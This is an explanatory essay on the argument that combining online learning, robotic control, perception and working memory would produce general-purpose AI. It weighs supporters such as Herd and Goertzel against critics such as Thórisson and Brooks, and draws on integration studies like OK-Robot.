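# Would combining online learning, robotic control, perception and working memory produce general-purpose AI?

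## The argument, its four parts and what "combining" means

General-purpose AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, including work outside its training. Researchers disagree about how to build one, and much of the disagreement is over what is still missing. Some people think only assembly is missing. They argue that separate fields already have machines that learn as they go (online learning), move robot bodies (robotic control), make sense of images and sound (perception), and keep track of a task in progress (working memory). They think joining these four parts would produce general-purpose AI with no new discovery. This is called the component-assembly argument.

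The list of four has no clear author. It is one form of an older argument, earlier versions of which divide intelligence into different parts. Peter Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) treats general intelligence as a limited number of distinct but tightly integrated components. According to *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition* (2015), two fields had each largely solved their own half of the problem, so human-like cognition now required combining the halves. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, published the same year, Chris Eliasmith wrote that brain-like chips (some of which learn while running), faster computers and better robots were converging on a new class of artificial agents, though the technology was not yet sufficient. The closest match is the Standard Model of the mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom put forward in cognitive science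 in 2017. Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists the model's assumptions, which include working memory, perception, motor control and learning that occurs "online and incrementally, as a side effect of performance". But the Standard Model also includes long-term memories, and it doesn't claim that the only remaining step is to combine the parts.

### Making tea in a strange kitchen

Suppose someone puts a household robot in a kitchen it has never seen and asks for a cup of tea, no sugar. The robot has to find the kettle, the tap, the tea and a cup. It has to fill the kettle, carry the extra weight, wait for the water to boil, and pour without scalding anyone. If the same person asks again next week, the robot should go straight to the right cupboard.

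*Perception* turns camera images, sound or touch into information the system can act on. In the kitchen this means telling the kettle apart from the other appliances, locating its handle in three dimensions, and noticing the click when it switches off. Networks trained on large collections of images do most of this work today, and language models increasingly do it too. A language model is a large network trained mainly to predict text, though current ones can usually read images and use tools as well. A system that recognises a kettle in a photograph may still be unable to grasp it, and perception alone would not let a robot fill it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) lists a typical weakness for each of several perception methods. For example, one robotics system processes video too slowly for reactive control, and a method based on three-dimensional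 scans has trouble detecting small obstacles.

*Robotic control* means choosing a robot's movements from moment to moment so that it completes a task. The program or trained network that does this is called a policy, and it maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, using the geometry and physics of the arm, or train one on recorded movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a newer kind of policy, a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the kettle" and outputs movements directly. On its own, a policy that is very good at lifting kettles can still fail at making tea. If it reacts only to the current image, it cannot tell whether it is time to pour, because a kettle that boiled a minute ago looks much the same as a cold one.

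*Working memory* does this. It holds and updates what the present task needs, such as the facts that the kettle has boiled, the cup is by the sink and no sugar is wanted. In a language model this role is played by the context window, which is the text and images the model can take into account at one time. Seth Herd's *Real AGI* names it as the machine counterpart of human working memory. Working memory cannot see or move anything, and its contents do not last. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *autonomy* that nothing in a model's short-term memory passes into the trained network by itself, so whatever drops out of that memory is lost. People can adapt the network afterwards by further training, known as fine-tuning, but the model cannot do this to itself while it runs.

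*Online learning*, or continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience while the system is in use. A robot with good enough perception, control and working memory could make its first cup of tea in an unfamiliar kitchen even if it retained nothing afterwards. Online learning matters from the second cup onwards, when the robot should already know where the tea is, that the cupboard door sticks, and how the kettle pours.

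Present systems approximate online learning mostly by taking notes. The harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory files and rules for acting, saves a line such as "tea is in the left cupboard" and puts it back into the context window next time. This works well for facts like that one, but it is much less clear what note would teach a robot hand to pour. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog essay, argues that reading and writing facts in an external store is not yet continual learning, because a system that learns must also refine its internal representations and generalise from one task to another. Changing the network itself comes closer to that, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. An online learner without senses or a body would also have no experience of a kitchen to learn from.

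The tea example also requires knowledge and planning that none of the four parts quite covers. The robot has to know that tea needs hot water, that people tend to keep tea near the kettle, and that the kettle has to be filled before it is boiled. In current systems, the language model provides both this knowledge and the planning that uses it. Someone who lists only the four parts is either counting knowledge and planning as part of working memory, which stretches the term, or taking them for granted.

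### A scheme for sorting the parts

Agents built around a language model do not divide neatly into these four parts. The most useful scheme for dividing them is CoALA, from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). It borrows from cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a mind made of separate parts such as memory, perception and action selection. The standard example is the hand-built system Soar. *MAPLE* (2026) takes its classification of memory from CoALA, and other designs from 2026 also build on CoALA.

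CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its available actions, and the cycle it uses to choose among them. Working memory connects the other parts and is a data structure that persists between calls to the language model. The surrounding code builds each prompt from part of it and writes the model's output back into it. CoALA groups perception and robotic control under "grounding". The agent converts images or sounds into text in working memory and sends commands in words to a robot planner, so for the model the physical world resembles a text game. In each cycle, the agent can reason or retrieve something from long-term memory before it chooses an action and carries it out.

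CoALA defines learning as writing to long-term memory. The agent can store a record of past episodes, a fact or a piece of its own program code, or it can change the language model's weights, the numbers that training sets. For example, an agent called Reflexion reviews its failed attempts and stores conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for later attempts. By this definition, online learning already exists in a simple form that takes little compute. It does not exist by the stricter definition in *Continual Learning*, because storing these conclusions changes nothing inside the network. Much of the dispute over whether online learning is missing comes from people using these two different definitions.

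Sumers and colleagues also sorted five well-known agents of the time by this scheme. The only one with a physical body, the robot system SayCan, had no long-term memory and took no learning actions. The two that did learn, Voyager and Generative Agents, acted only in digital worlds. So as of 2023 none of the five combined all four parts, although each part appeared in at least one of them.

The same division appears in Arunkumar and colleagues' more mathematical description of the agent's loop. At time *t* the agent receives an observation, Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ), where S is the true state of the world and Φ is the perception function, which captures only part of that state. The agent then updates its memory, Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁), using the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from its last action. The language model produces new reasoning Zₜ from Mₜ and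 Oₜ, and the policy produces an action Aₜ from Zₜ and Mₜ. These steps include perception, memory and control. The language model's weights, θ, have no time index, so they are the same at every step. For the robot to learn in the strict sense, the loop would need another equation giving θₜ₊₁ in terms of θₜ and what has just happened. Arunkumar and colleagues treat permanent changes to the weights under a separate heading.

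### Three things "combine" can mean

People who say that the parts only need combining can have quite different machines in mind.

In traditional robotics, combining means connecting separate modules so that they can pass messages. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes the usual division into perception, localisation, navigation, planning and control, with reusable software for particular functions, such as Nav2 for navigation and MoveIt for planning arm movements. In the kitchen, a perception module would report the kettle's position as coordinates, a planner would turn the coordinates into a path for the hand, and a controller would drive the motors along that path. The form in which one part passes information or commands to another is called the interface, and it limits what the receiving part can take into account. If the message has room for a position but not for "the handle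 is wet", the planner can't allow for the wet handle. Cognitive architectures work in a similar way. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes the successor to the Standard Model, in which perception, motor control and the store of facts each have a buffer in working memory. On every cycle the system selects one action, which changes what working memory contains.

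Another arrangement puts a language model at the centre and lets it call the other parts as tools. The model reads the request, queries a vision system for the kettle's location, calls a movement policy to grasp it, and checks the result. It chooses which parts to use, and in what order, as it goes, rather than following a sequence fixed in advance. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, a forum post, compares this to a company in which a manager contracts work out to specialists, and argues that the first systems resembling AGI will likely have this shape. But the language model was already the most general part by far, so if the whole system turns out to be general, it is hard to say how much of that generality comes from combining the parts.

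Combining could also mean having no separate parts. One network can train end to end on text, images and robot movements together, which means it learns everything from raw input to final output, with no hand-built stages between. "Perception" and "control" are then names for things the network can do, and nobody could remove one and keep the other. A VLA already combines two of the four parts, perception and control, this way.

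Real systems mix these arrangements. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* describes Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models from Google DeepMind, as including a VLA that moves a humanoid robot's whole body and a separate model that acts as a reasoning agent. The VLA fuses perception and control.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the component-assembly argument needs four claims, and its critics do not all reject the same one.

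1. **Each part exists at sufficient quality.** People who think that online learning does not yet exist in usable form reject this premise, as do those who doubt that robots are dexterous enough. The word "sufficient" carries much of the weight. Eliasmith and his laboratory built Spaun, a simulated brain with a working memory that performed eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. A later version could also adapt online to changes in how its body moved, according to the Foresight Institute's *How to build a brain*. Spaun therefore had all four parts in some form, and it was nowhere near general-purpose AI.

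2. **The parts can be joined without losing that quality.** This is the target of those who say that joining is the hard part. *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (2023) notes that robotics research has mostly joined components case by case and has left the general question to software developers. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, explain how modules that are each correct can still fail together, because they rest on incompatible assumptions or their interfaces do not match. A reader commenting on *Real AGI* takes the opposite view: engineers know integration trouble well, and if the components work together in theory, it is "a predictably solvable challenge".

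3. **The list is complete.** Rival lists contain things that the four parts leave out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the missing capabilities, in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. Even the longer Standard Model drew the complaint of "a glaring omission" from Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*.

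4. **A system with all the parts would count as general-purpose AI.** This depends on the definition. Miessler (2025), in *We have Enough AI for AGI*, argued that the models of early 2025 were already good enough and lacked only orchestration, but he was speaking of "Functional AGI", a system good enough to replace a human knowledge worker. He keeps "Technical AGI" for AI that can generalise its knowledge and learning. One can grant him the weaker kind and still doubt that an assembled system would cope with work outside its training. The tea robot raises a similar doubt from the other side, since it could succeed in every kitchen in the country and be unable to draft a contract.

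The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Researchers can test the first two fairly directly by building the parts and joining them. The claims about completeness and about what counts as "general-purpose" are harder to test because they depend partly on what people want the term to cover.

People who expect a single network trained on everything to succeed do not have to reject any of the four parts. They think joining finished parts is unnecessary because a large enough network will acquire all the abilities together. If they are right, general-purpose AI might still arrive without a new discovery, but not as a result of assembling the parts. Their approach also raises the question of lost quality, since training on robot movements may improve a network's grasp of language and images or damage it. This effect of training on one task on performance at another is called transfer.

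## The case that the parts exist and only need joining

Seth Herd made the fullest modern version of this argument. In 2023, after about twenty years studying how the brain produces deliberate, goal-directed thought, he applied that work to language models. He argued that a bare language model resembles a person with an excellent automatic command of language but no goals, senses, memory of past events or executive function. Executive function covers the ways a mind directs its own processing, such as noticing that an approach has failed and switching to another. Herd thought that ordinary software around the model could supply all of these, that crude versions were already running, and that each would make the others more useful. He called such systems language model cognitive architectures.

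### What software can add to a language model

With a chatbot, the user provides the executive function. She sets a goal, writes a prompt, judges the answer, and tries different wording if it is poor. AutoGPT, an open-source script from early 2023, gave that job to the model. The user typed in a goal, the script prompted the model to split it into subgoals, and each subgoal led to an action such as a web search. The script then called the model again to judge whether the subgoal had been achieved, and either retried or moved on. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or drifted off task, which reminded Herd of patients with damage to the front of the brain. He suggested two simple repairs, periodically asking the model whether its recent steps look repetitive and periodically pasting the main goal back into the prompt.

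For episodic memory, the memory of particular events, the script turned each saved step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieved only the closest matches when something similar came up. For senses, Herd pointed to HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT read short descriptions of specialised models in an online library, picked one and called it. This let a language model locate and count the objects in a photograph. The model needed between one and forty examples to learn the format of the calls, and many calls still failed.

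Herd was fitting these pieces into an old design, the cognitive architecture ACT-R, in which a central component selects the next mental step by matching rules against the contents of working memory. He proposed replacing that component with a language model, which could select the steps and also do much of the thinking. He expected quick progress because writing a script around someone else's model costs very little compared with training one, so individuals and small firms could contribute. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong, since each call to a large model takes time and money, some of the difficulties might be more fundamental than they looked, and larger models might overtake the approach.

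### How one part makes another more useful

One of Herd's examples is an agent that orders a hairbrush online. Suppose that on the first attempt the shop's search box returns nothing for "hairbrush". The agent reasons through the possibilities and tries several. After twenty calls to the model, it discovers that the shop lists hairbrushes as "detangling tools" and saves that fact in one sentence.

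A month later the user wants another brush. The agent first predicts that finding the item is likely to be the hard part of the job. It uses that prediction as its memory query, so the search returns the sentence about detangling tools rather than a dozen old records of typing in a delivery address. The agent then finds the brush almost at once. It used executive function to choose what to look up and memory to retrieve the result of its earlier reasoning, so it didn't have to repeat that reasoning.

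The size of the gain depends on a few quantities. Let *R* be the number of calls the problem takes from scratch, *s* the cost of saving the note, *r* the cost of each later search, and *p* the chance that a search returns the right note. If the agent starts from scratch whenever the search fails, then over *n* later orders it saves

*n*(*pR* − *r*) − *s*

calls. With *R* = 20, *s* = *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, five later orders save 74 calls out of 100. With *p* = 0.05 the agent ends up one call worse off than if it had no memory at all. The formula also leaves out the case where the search returns a wrong note and the agent believes it, which can be more expensive still. So the benefit is real but conditional on good retrieval, and in *Real AGI* Herd himself called the text-based memory of the time poorly implemented.

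Besides the modest benefit of saving calls on problems already solved, Herd expected that an agent could carry out plans too long to hold in working memory. It could plan in a few large steps, store the details of each, and retrieve them when it reached that step.

The roboticist Eric Jang (2026) describes a working arrangement that combines reasoning, storage and reuse in a loop and does useful work. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help him rebuild the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and gave it a standard procedure for experiments: create a dated folder, write and run a script, save the data, draw conclusions, and write a report on what is now known and what is not. In one request he asked for ten experiments in a row, each within a fixed computing budget, with the model reviewing all earlier results before choosing the next one. He now leaves such jobs running overnight and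 reads the reports in the morning. Jang did not compare it with an agent that had no reports to consult, so the example doesn't show how much the stored results contribute.

Ben Goertzel named this sort of benefit "cognitive synergy" long before language models could do any of it. He starts from the idea that a mind has several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and episodes, each with its own way of learning. Any one of these processes working alone soon faces too many possibilities to search. A logical reasoner, for example, can draw endless conclusions from what it knows, most of them useless. When it gets stuck, memory of a similar episode can suggest which line to follow, and the reasoner can in turn explain why that episode turned out as it did. Goertzel thinks achieving general intelligence with a practical amount of computing depends on this mutual help.

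Herd and Goertzel agree that the parts should help each other, but their theories require different kinds of connection. In Goertzel's theory, when one process gets stuck, another must be able to use its half-finished results, so he built his OpenCog software around a shared store of knowledge. Herd thought that short passages of ordinary language and simple software calls would carry enough information for a good deal of cognitive work. If he is right, joining the parts takes little effort, because language models already read and write text. For Goertzel, joining them is a large part of the problem. He has also argued that a system with only some of the parts may show very little of the benefit. This makes his theory hard to test, because a disappointing prototype would be only weak evidence against it.

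### How many ingredients are left

Peter Voss was similarly optimistic in *Essentials of general intelligence*. He reduced the basic requirements to senses, a coherent store of knowledge that updates continually, and outputs that can adapt. He thought the hardware and software of 2002 were adequate, given the right design. His target was roughly animal-level ability, and he deliberately left language, abstract thought and formal logic for later.

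Voss supports the assembly argument less clearly than his short list suggests. He wanted all knowledge and skill to be in one self-organising network, and he warned that designs made of loosely coupled parts often create communication bottlenecks and limit what a system can teach itself. Researchers have since done the opposite of nearly everything he recommended. Their biggest successes came from networks with a fixed structure, trained in bulk on text, and machines could write essays and prove theorems before they could reliably load a dishwasher. This counts against his judgement that animal-level ability should come first and that 2002 technology was enough, but it doesn't refute his list of requirements, since today's models still do not update themselves as he wanted.

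Jang began writing a book in 2019 and finished it after the release of ChatGPT. In the introduction, he disagreed with researchers who thought that human-level AI still lacked a handful of crucial ingredients. "All the ingredients are within reach", he wrote. He expected someone to build a machine within the decade with the same intelligence, emotional capability and "aliveness" as a person, which is more than most definitions of general-purpose AI require.

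"Within reach" is a weaker claim than "already here", and Jang's ingredients are not parts in Herd's sense. The six chapters on them include artificial life, learning with a human in the loop, robots that learn in the real world, and building a team. These are research programmes and ways of working, which nobody could connect with a software interface. Jang did start from the complaint that there was too little research on how to assemble the pieces, but by the time he finished the book, general-purpose models had advanced so far that the complaint had lost much of its force.

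Jang's later writing moves further from the idea that the parts only need joining. In *Leaving 1X* (2026), a note on his departure from the humanoid robot company 1X, he attributes progress in applied deep learning to a few "magical objects" that generalise far better than anyone would expect. His examples are language models, video-generation models and reasoning. The engineer's job is to notice such an object and put it to work in the robot, which still involves some joining, but most of the ability comes from the object.

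Nando de Freitas and John Carmack only partly fit among the supporters of the assembly argument, though they are often grouped with them. De Freitas was a research director at DeepMind in May 2022, when it published Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and move a robot arm. Within days he wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that scale was now what mattered. His open-ended list of remaining work included bigger, safer and more efficient models, faster sampling, smarter memory, more kinds of input, innovative data, and "on/offline", which presumably refers to learning during use as well as from stored data. Three of the four parts in the assembly argument are recognisable in that list, but he was describing improvements to one network, and he expected solving these problems of scale to deliver AGI.

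Much of that list has since come true. Models are larger and more efficient, routinely handle images, and take in far more text at once. Learning during use has progressed least. Reasoning wasn't on the list, but it became one of the main sources of progress in the following years.

Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, said in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that probably only a handful of key insights were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope. He thought the finished program might run to tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write. The missing insights would still be discoveries, however simple, so his view differs from the assembly argument, in which no discovery is needed. People nevertheless quote him to support the view that general-purpose AI is mostly an engineering job. His company, Keen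 Technologies, has since worked on agents that learn in real time from playing Atari games, so he evidently does not regard online learning as a finished part.

### The exchange under "Real AGI"

The most direct argument about how hard the parts would be to join took place in the comments on *Real AGI*, which Herd posted in 2024. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, around the same time. By then, Herd's list of things to add had become reasoning, reflection on one's own thinking, autonomy and continuous learning. He wrote that adding each "seems relatively easy (compared to developing language models)".

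A commenter asked why integrating these abilities should be easier than building a language model, since he expected it to be much harder. Herd answered that each ability relies mostly on strengths language models already have. He said OpenAI's o1 showed how straightforward reasoning was once models had reached the level of GPT-4, and reflection only required the system to apply its intelligence to itself. In his view, autonomy already existed, although models needed to get better at choosing subgoals. He gave rough schemes for every type of learning except episodic memory, which he declined to detail because he did not want to speed up AI development. He added that he had some inside information that another type of learning was working very well in at least one project. The commenter still thought, based on his model of cognition, that a lot of work remained, and he wanted to see how well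 o1 performed in use.

Another objection, from a commenter, was that connecting AI subsystems is "predictably harder than you're implying". He argued that people are terrible at designing general intelligence, and that the only thing that has worked is "optimization under minimal structural assumptions", meaning that engineers specify as little as possible and let training find the solution. On this view, no one can write the connections between memory, perception and action by hand. The system will have to learn them, that learning will be the bottleneck, and a single system trained in a somewhat clever way may well reach general intelligence before a combined one does.

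Herd conceded that connecting components of cognitive architectures had been "a nightmare" in two major projects he had worked on. (One design he worked on was meant to link ACT-R with brain-like neural networks, but in practice it only linked ACT-R to a vision network that supplied visual information.) He thought language models had changed the situation because they are good at controlling other subsystems and taking in information from them. He used "easy" to mean that something could well happen within five years. A sceptic in the thread replied that "agency is not sequence prediction + a few hacks" and thought five years was too soon, though he wasn't sure.

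Herd credited the point about language models to Nathan Helm-Burger. Helm-Burger accepted the objection for "dumb subsystems", but wrote that "the picture changes when one of the subsystems is general intelligence". He pointed to a run of successes in using language models to control robots, which came as the models became just general enough, even though robotics is always hard. He predicted that other barriers, such as operating a body or a keyboard and mouse, would fall faster than past trends suggested.

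For the remaining connections, those inside the general part to memory, repeated reasoning and the senses, Helm-Burger relied on a precedent. A couple of years earlier he had argued that language models would soon handle images, and that once one group managed it the rest would follow. People had told him to expect a gradual change over more than five years, but by 2024 the leading models routinely read images. A commenter replied that this had never surprised him, because images are still a token prediction problem, in which the model predicts the next small piece of data as it does with text. He thought the remaining problems needed somewhat more insight.

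### Which steps hold up

The argument relies heavily on the precedent of images, which is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence for adding parts from outside. HuggingGPT did add vision that way, with a language model sending requests to a separate image program. But the method that became standard turns an image into vectors of the kind the language model already uses for words, and trains the network on both. The connection was learned, as the objector said it would have to be, but learning it didn't slow progress much, so both sides were partly right. The web also happened to contain billions of images with text beside them. Nothing comparable existed for the forces in a hand as it pours from a kettle, or for a year of one household's habits, so quick success with images does not by itself mean quick success with those.

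Reasoning developed in a similar way. Jang recounts that in 2023 people tried to improve language models by prompting them to reflect on their answers and having other models check the output, and later by adding a search procedure that could backtrack. Careful evaluation showed that the prompting and checking tricks did not make models generally smarter, and the search procedure never caught on. He thinks the models' internal capacity for reasoning was too weak for any method of drawing it out to work. The Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded by training a strong base model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

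o1 is a weaker example than Herd suggested when he cited it to show how easily reasoning can be added. He was right that it came soon after GPT-4, but it came from changing the network, and the change had side effects. DeepSeek's first reasoning model became worse at writing and at answering open-ended questions, and the company needed four more stages of training to recover the lost ability and make the reasoning readable. This is a small piece of evidence against the second premise.

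Part of Jang's history also supports Herd's view. Researchers had earlier tried rewarding a model only for correct final answers, without success, but the method worked once the starting model was good enough. Jang concludes that a method that fails with a weak model may succeed with a strong one. The same could be true of scripts and memory files. AutoGPT achieved little of practical use in 2023, and when a commenter on *Real AGI* said he wasn't convinced that language model agents were useful for anything, Herd replied "Me either!", adding that he was convinced they would be. By early 2026 Jang was describing coding agents, which run a loop much like AutoGPT's, as automated scientists. The loop had become valuable because the model inside it had improved.

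Helm-Burger's prediction about bodies has also held up so far. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, reports that general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 now perform robot tasks "quite competently" without robot-specific training. He once believed that home robots would need millions of hours of recordings of people remotely operating robots in customers' homes. He now thinks that broad data, such as first-person video, can supply most of the general ability, with a small amount of data from the particular robot added at the end to teach control. He forecast that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, initially for enthusiasts, and would not be useful enough to replace a person. A general model evidently makes it easier to connect to a body, but the small final step Jang describes is itself training, so this connection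 is also learned.

The case for memory and learning has much less support. Herd called every kind of learning on his list "straightforwardly implementable", including changes to the model's weights from its own experience, but did not say how the network would avoid losing old skills. He also did not share the details of his scheme for better episodic memory or of the project he had heard about. When pressed, he asked whether the doubters could be sure he was wrong. That is a reason to prepare for the possibility, but it is not evidence that it is likely. He may well have had a good idea, but readers of the exchange had no way to check it, and they needed to check online learning more than any of the other three parts.

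## The case that joining the parts is the hard problem

Herd admitted in the *Real AGI* exchange that connecting components had gone badly in two projects he had worked on. Kristinn Thórisson, an Icelandic AI researcher, was more pessimistic. He spent close to two decades building systems from many separate modules, including software for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, and by 2009 he had decided that this approach was very unlikely to lead to general intelligence.

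### Abilities that have no module of their own

In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) describes how researchers divide intelligence into pieces small enough for a student or a small team to solve in a few years. Nothing guarantees that the pieces will fit when someone puts them back together. A vision group and a planning group may make different assumptions about what counts as an object, how certain a fact has to be, or how long a step may take. Thórisson adds that the field mostly chose its divisions by likely application, with little guidance from any theory of how a mind is organised.

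He knew that modules could be joined, because he had built systems with more than 80 of them. His ASIMO software combined vision, speech and gesture well enough for the robot to play board games with children. Another system, an artificial radio host, learned during conversation to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses.

His objection concerns what he calls transversal functions, which affect nearly everything a mind does. His main examples are attention and learning. By attention he means deciding which parts of the system should be working, and on what. Suppose the tea robot hears a pan boil over while it is pouring. Something has to stop the hand, turn the camera and put the rest of the plan on hold. A separate attention module could send those commands, but they would work only if the builders had designed every other module to handle interruptions, half-finished work and changing priorities.

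Learning raises the same difficulty. If the robot discovers that the kettle's handle is loose, this should affect how it looks at handles and grips them, how fast it pours and what it plans to carry. A learning module cannot make those changes if the other modules cannot be modified from outside and accept only the data formats their programmers foresaw. Some may be commercial products that nobody on the team can legally alter. Such a system can learn inside one module but cannot change how its modules interact, which Thórisson thinks limits it to the kinds of problem its designers had in mind.

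Thórisson put the practical limit of ordinary software methods at around five or six medium-sized systems running in parallel. His own method raised the limit to systems with millions of lines of code. But he thought the improvement was linear at best, while the hard-to-understand interactions between modules grew exponentially. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), he recalled trying to extend the method to attention, reasoning and learning. No redesign worked, and he came to regard every method of that kind as "grossly insufficient".

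Thórisson calls hand-built AI "constructionist". He proposed replacing it with constructivist AI, in which people write a small seed program that then writes and reorganises its own code as it interacts with the world. The system could rearrange only components whose workings it could inspect, so he wanted hundreds of thousands of tiny ones, each about as long as a short function. It would also need to track how long its own computations take. His group built a prototype, AERA, which learned to conduct spoken interviews by observing people in a television-style interview. Even so, Thórisson wrote in *A New Constructivist AI* (2012) that no architecture yet combined the transversal functions in one system. Ten years later, in *The Future of AI Research* (2022), Thórisson and Minsky were still calling for a new kind of system that would unify causal knowledge, self-directed learning and the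 making of meaning.

His experience shows that one careful group, using one family of methods, could not get these functions out of hand-written modules, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could. The most general systems built since then, language models, fit neither of his categories. People designed their fixed structure, which he would have thought too rigid, but training sets their internal connections, and he was right that programmers would not write those by hand. Language models also contain a mechanism called attention, which lets any part of the input affect the processing of later parts. Attention provides some of what he wanted from a transversal function, but it does not contribute to lasting learning.

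### Dividing the mind in the wrong places

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that intelligence does not divide into the usual parts. In the standard design, perception produces a description of the world, reasoning turns that description into a plan, and an action module carries out the plan.

One of his reasons is that producing the description is most of the difficulty. To report "a kettle on a counter", a perception module must decide which of countless details matter. The reasoning that remains is often easy. Researchers who studied reasoning alone did this work themselves when they typed in the description, so they were testing their programs on inputs that no camera would deliver. Another reason is that the right description depends on the body and the task. A robot that only has to avoid the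 kettle needs to know very little about it, while one that has to pour from it needs the position of the handle and some idea of the weight. Someone who builds a perception module without knowing what it will be used for has no clear way to decide which details it should report.

Brooks divided his robots by activity instead. In an early one, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. Each layer ran from sensors to motors, so Brooks saw no division between central and peripheral parts. He got each layer working in the real world before he added another. The layers exchanged very little information, since each could sense the world directly.

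In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature can go only so far without concepts. To follow the instruction "no sugar", for example, the tea robot needs something inside it that stands for sugar, even when there is no sugar in the room to sense.

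The later history supports both men. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, an essay from 2018, Brooks credited his approach with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. Most of them clean floors, and none can make tea. He also wrote that no combination of the main approaches to AI had produced anything close to human-level intelligence. As an example of what was missing, he said that a network able to caption a photograph of a Frisbee game could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. The essay predates modern language models, which can all answer that question.

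By then Brooks had also become more open to modules. In the last essay of the series, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he recommended building some important ones in advance, because he expected that to be quicker than leaving everything to learning. His condition was that people combine them inside a system that has a continuing existence and does something real. So his later position is compatible with assembling AI from parts, as long as the builders choose the boundaries between the parts carefully and test them inside a whole machine.

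### What goes wrong at the joins

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) shows several of these problems in ordinary homes. It joined ready-made models for recognising objects, finding a route and choosing a grasp, without further training. A user named an object and a destination, and the robot fetched the object and dropped it there. The robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts in ten homes that were new to it. This was better than the 33% achieved by the winner of a 2023 competition on a similar task, but the robot still failed about four times in ten.

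Some failures came from mismatched representations. The robot's map stored what it had seen as vectors from CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text. To find an object, the robot turned the request into a CLIP vector too and looked for the closest match. Small changes in wording could make this fail, so "grey eyeglass box" led to the right object but "grey eye glass box" did not. Retrieving the wrong object was the most common single cause of failure, at 9.3%. The parts could also have different criteria for success. A navigation system that only has to look at an object can stop at a safe distance, but the hand can only pick up an object within reach. Liu and colleagues had to write a new scoring rule that balanced closeness, room for the gripper and clearance from obstacles.

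Modules also perform worse when their inputs are worse than those they were designed for. Transparent objects produced faulty three-dimensional scans, which led the grasping model to propose faulty grasps. The model also had not been designed for this robot's gripper. The researchers then tidied the rooms, improved the wording of the requests and left out objects that were too large, slippery or see-through. Success rose to 82.4% with the same parts and the same connections. Much of the original loss therefore came from real homes supplying inputs that did not suit the parts.

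Correcting one module's mistakes can also make the result worse, when another module has adapted to them. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that captioned photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate captions without access to the picture, and a ranker chose the best. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one stage, then ran the later stages on the corrected version. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Removing the error made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead.

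Such cases were a minority. Correcting all three stages raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 86.9%, so improving the parts did improve the whole system. The designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting it raised the share only to 68.0%, while correcting the ranker alone raised it to 73.6%.

*Differences in speed* between the parts cause another problem. In 1979 an outdoor robot at Stanford called the Cart took about 15 minutes to move one metre, by which time the shadows it was using as landmarks could have moved. Current robots are far faster, but their parts still run at different speeds. If a hand moves at 20 centimetres a second and a planner takes two seconds to respond, the hand travels 40 centimetres before the response arrives. Engineers usually let the fast part react on its own. Brooks describes a four-legged robot, Cheetah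 3, that climbs stairs without vision because low-level behaviours adjust each leg as soon as a step goes wrong. A slower vision system could then guide where it heads. This works when the slow part's guidance stays valid for a few seconds. It works less well if a child reaches for the kettle while the robot is pouring, because the robot must both understand what is happening and react quickly. Researchers have since measured the effect of this delay when the slow part is a language model.

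Before anyone can repair a join, they have to know which module caused the failure. In the study by Nushi and colleagues, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. All three modules contributed to the error. The detector listed the word "blender" with a low score, the language model built an odd sentence around it, and the ranker chose that sentence.

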